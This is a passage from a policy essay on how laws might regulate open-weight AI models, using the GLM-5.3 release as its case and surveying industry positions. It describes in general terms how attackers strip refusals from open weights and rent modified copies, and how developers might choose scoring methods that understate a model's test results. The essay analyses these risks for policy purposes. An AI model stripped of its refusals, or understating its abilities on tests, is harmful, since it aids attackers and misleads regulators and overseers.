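| EU guidelines | One third of the original, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-5.3 | About 700 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with a cost above $10 million | About 9,400 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | About 31,000 |

The multiples are probably too low, because the 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP figure assumes that Anthropic's chips were busy with arithmetic the whole time.

GLM-5.3 itself may fall below the thresholds for original developers. Its pretraining took an estimated 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifteenth of California's threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. GLM-5.3 would reach that level only if its post-training used at least about half as much compute as its pretraining. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, well below the $500 million at which heavier duties begin in California and New York.

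### Thresholds based on capability or effect

Compute is a poor guide to what post-training adds, though it is a convenient legal test because it is easy to calculate and developers can estimate it before training begins. Z.ai attributes every improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 to post-training, including the rise in the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. A threshold based on capability could cover that change however much compute it took. The AI Act already partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

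A legal threshold based on test scores would need precise rules for testing. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 on one benchmark was about five times Anthropic's score for the same model, because the two organisations scored attempts differently. A developer close to a legal limit would have a strong incentive to choose the method that gave the lower score. It might also stop looking for better ways to bring out the model's abilities, so the law would need to let independent testers check the developer's testing.

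Even a good capability threshold would miss the removal of refusals, which changes a model's behaviour but not its capability. To cover this, a law would have to refer to a modification's effect on behaviour. For example, it might apply when someone changes a model so that it answers a specified set of dangerous requests it previously refused.

Such a rule would cover modifications that take little compute, but it could also restrict security researchers and people working with harmless models. A small model without refusals may know too little to be dangerous. The rule could exempt many of these people by applying only to models above a capability threshold, and only when someone publishes a modified copy or sells access to it. Private research would then remain legal, while a company like Abliteration AI would have duties under the rule.

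The effect of a modification would still be hard to measure. The original GLM-5.3 already complied with most requests presented as an exercise, so a modification would appear to have a large effect in a test of blunt requests and a much smaller one in a test with false explanations. Enforcement would also depend on finding the person responsible, and anyone can upload a model under a false name.

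### Positions on open weights

Anthropic's strongest argument is that defenders who get a powerful model first can fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Publishing the model's weights gives both groups access at the same time, and attackers can remove its refusals. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as favouring a more cautious approach to open models.

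Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar warning three days after Z.ai's announcement. Both companies sell access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on free alternatives. Lawfare, citing Axios, repeats a claim by an anonymous source close to the Trump administration that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. A single anonymous source is weak evidence of such lobbying.

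Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models. The case for this is strongest if Chinese companies will keep publishing theirs anyway. American restraint would then do little to keep capable models from attackers, and businesses that need open weights would build on Chinese ones. Nvidia also has a lot to gain from the spread of open models, because many people run and fine-tune them on its chips.

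Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. If only a few companies control the most capable models, those companies also decide who may use them and on what terms. Seger also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, which recommends work on data filtering, tampering tests and staged release. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can value openness and still decide that a particular model needs more testing.

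Some supporters also compare open models with Linux, the open-source operating system, whose users find and repair its flaws. The comparison works well for defects that a model's users want fixed, but less well for missing refusals. A company running Linux wants the latest security fix, whereas an attacker with an old model has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models, objected to calls for restrictions after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he thinks critics wrongly treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed. They also assume that anyone who downloads the weights can match the model's performance, but running it well takes compute and suitable software.

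Later events give these objections mixed support. The gap did change, but AISI found that it shrank. Running GLM-5.3 takes expensive hardware, but an attacker who can rent access to a modified copy doesn't need to own any. Lambert also expected strong cyber abilities to spread whatever any one developer did, and called GLM-5.3 a step towards their "inevitable proliferation", in a post that traeai quotes. If that is right, restricting releases can delay this spread, and much depends on how defenders use the extra time. Saxe similarly argues that the debate should move beyond keeping the strongest models away from attackers.

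Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought the case for a ban was weaker because no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to the model by early October. That is a reasonable argument against treating the release as an immediate disaster, but it is a weaker guide to the next release. A more capable model could do more harm, and Z.ai could not have taken GLM-5.3 back if attacks had followed.

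Z.ai argues that defenders need open tools because so much of the software they protect is vulnerable. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects with one of its models. But Z.ai could run those scans on its own machines without publishing the weights. The Hugging Face investigation is better evidence for its position, because the investigators needed a model that would answer their questions without an outside company's filters.

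Z.ai has commercial reasons for openness, since popular free weights can attract customers to its paid subscriptions and API. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. But Z.ai publicly acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify GLM-5.3 after release.

The US government has supported open models while growing more concerned about Chinese ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to develop open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. In August 2026, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) describes White House plans, first reported by Reuters, to make other countries choose between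 the US and China in AI.

The best argument for encouraging open models while the government tests them is that this approach keeps the benefits of American models and lets defenders learn what Chinese ones can do. Restrictions on American developers would not bind Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot. They could still matter if an American company were about to release a model well ahead of every other open one, because its release would then add the most risk.
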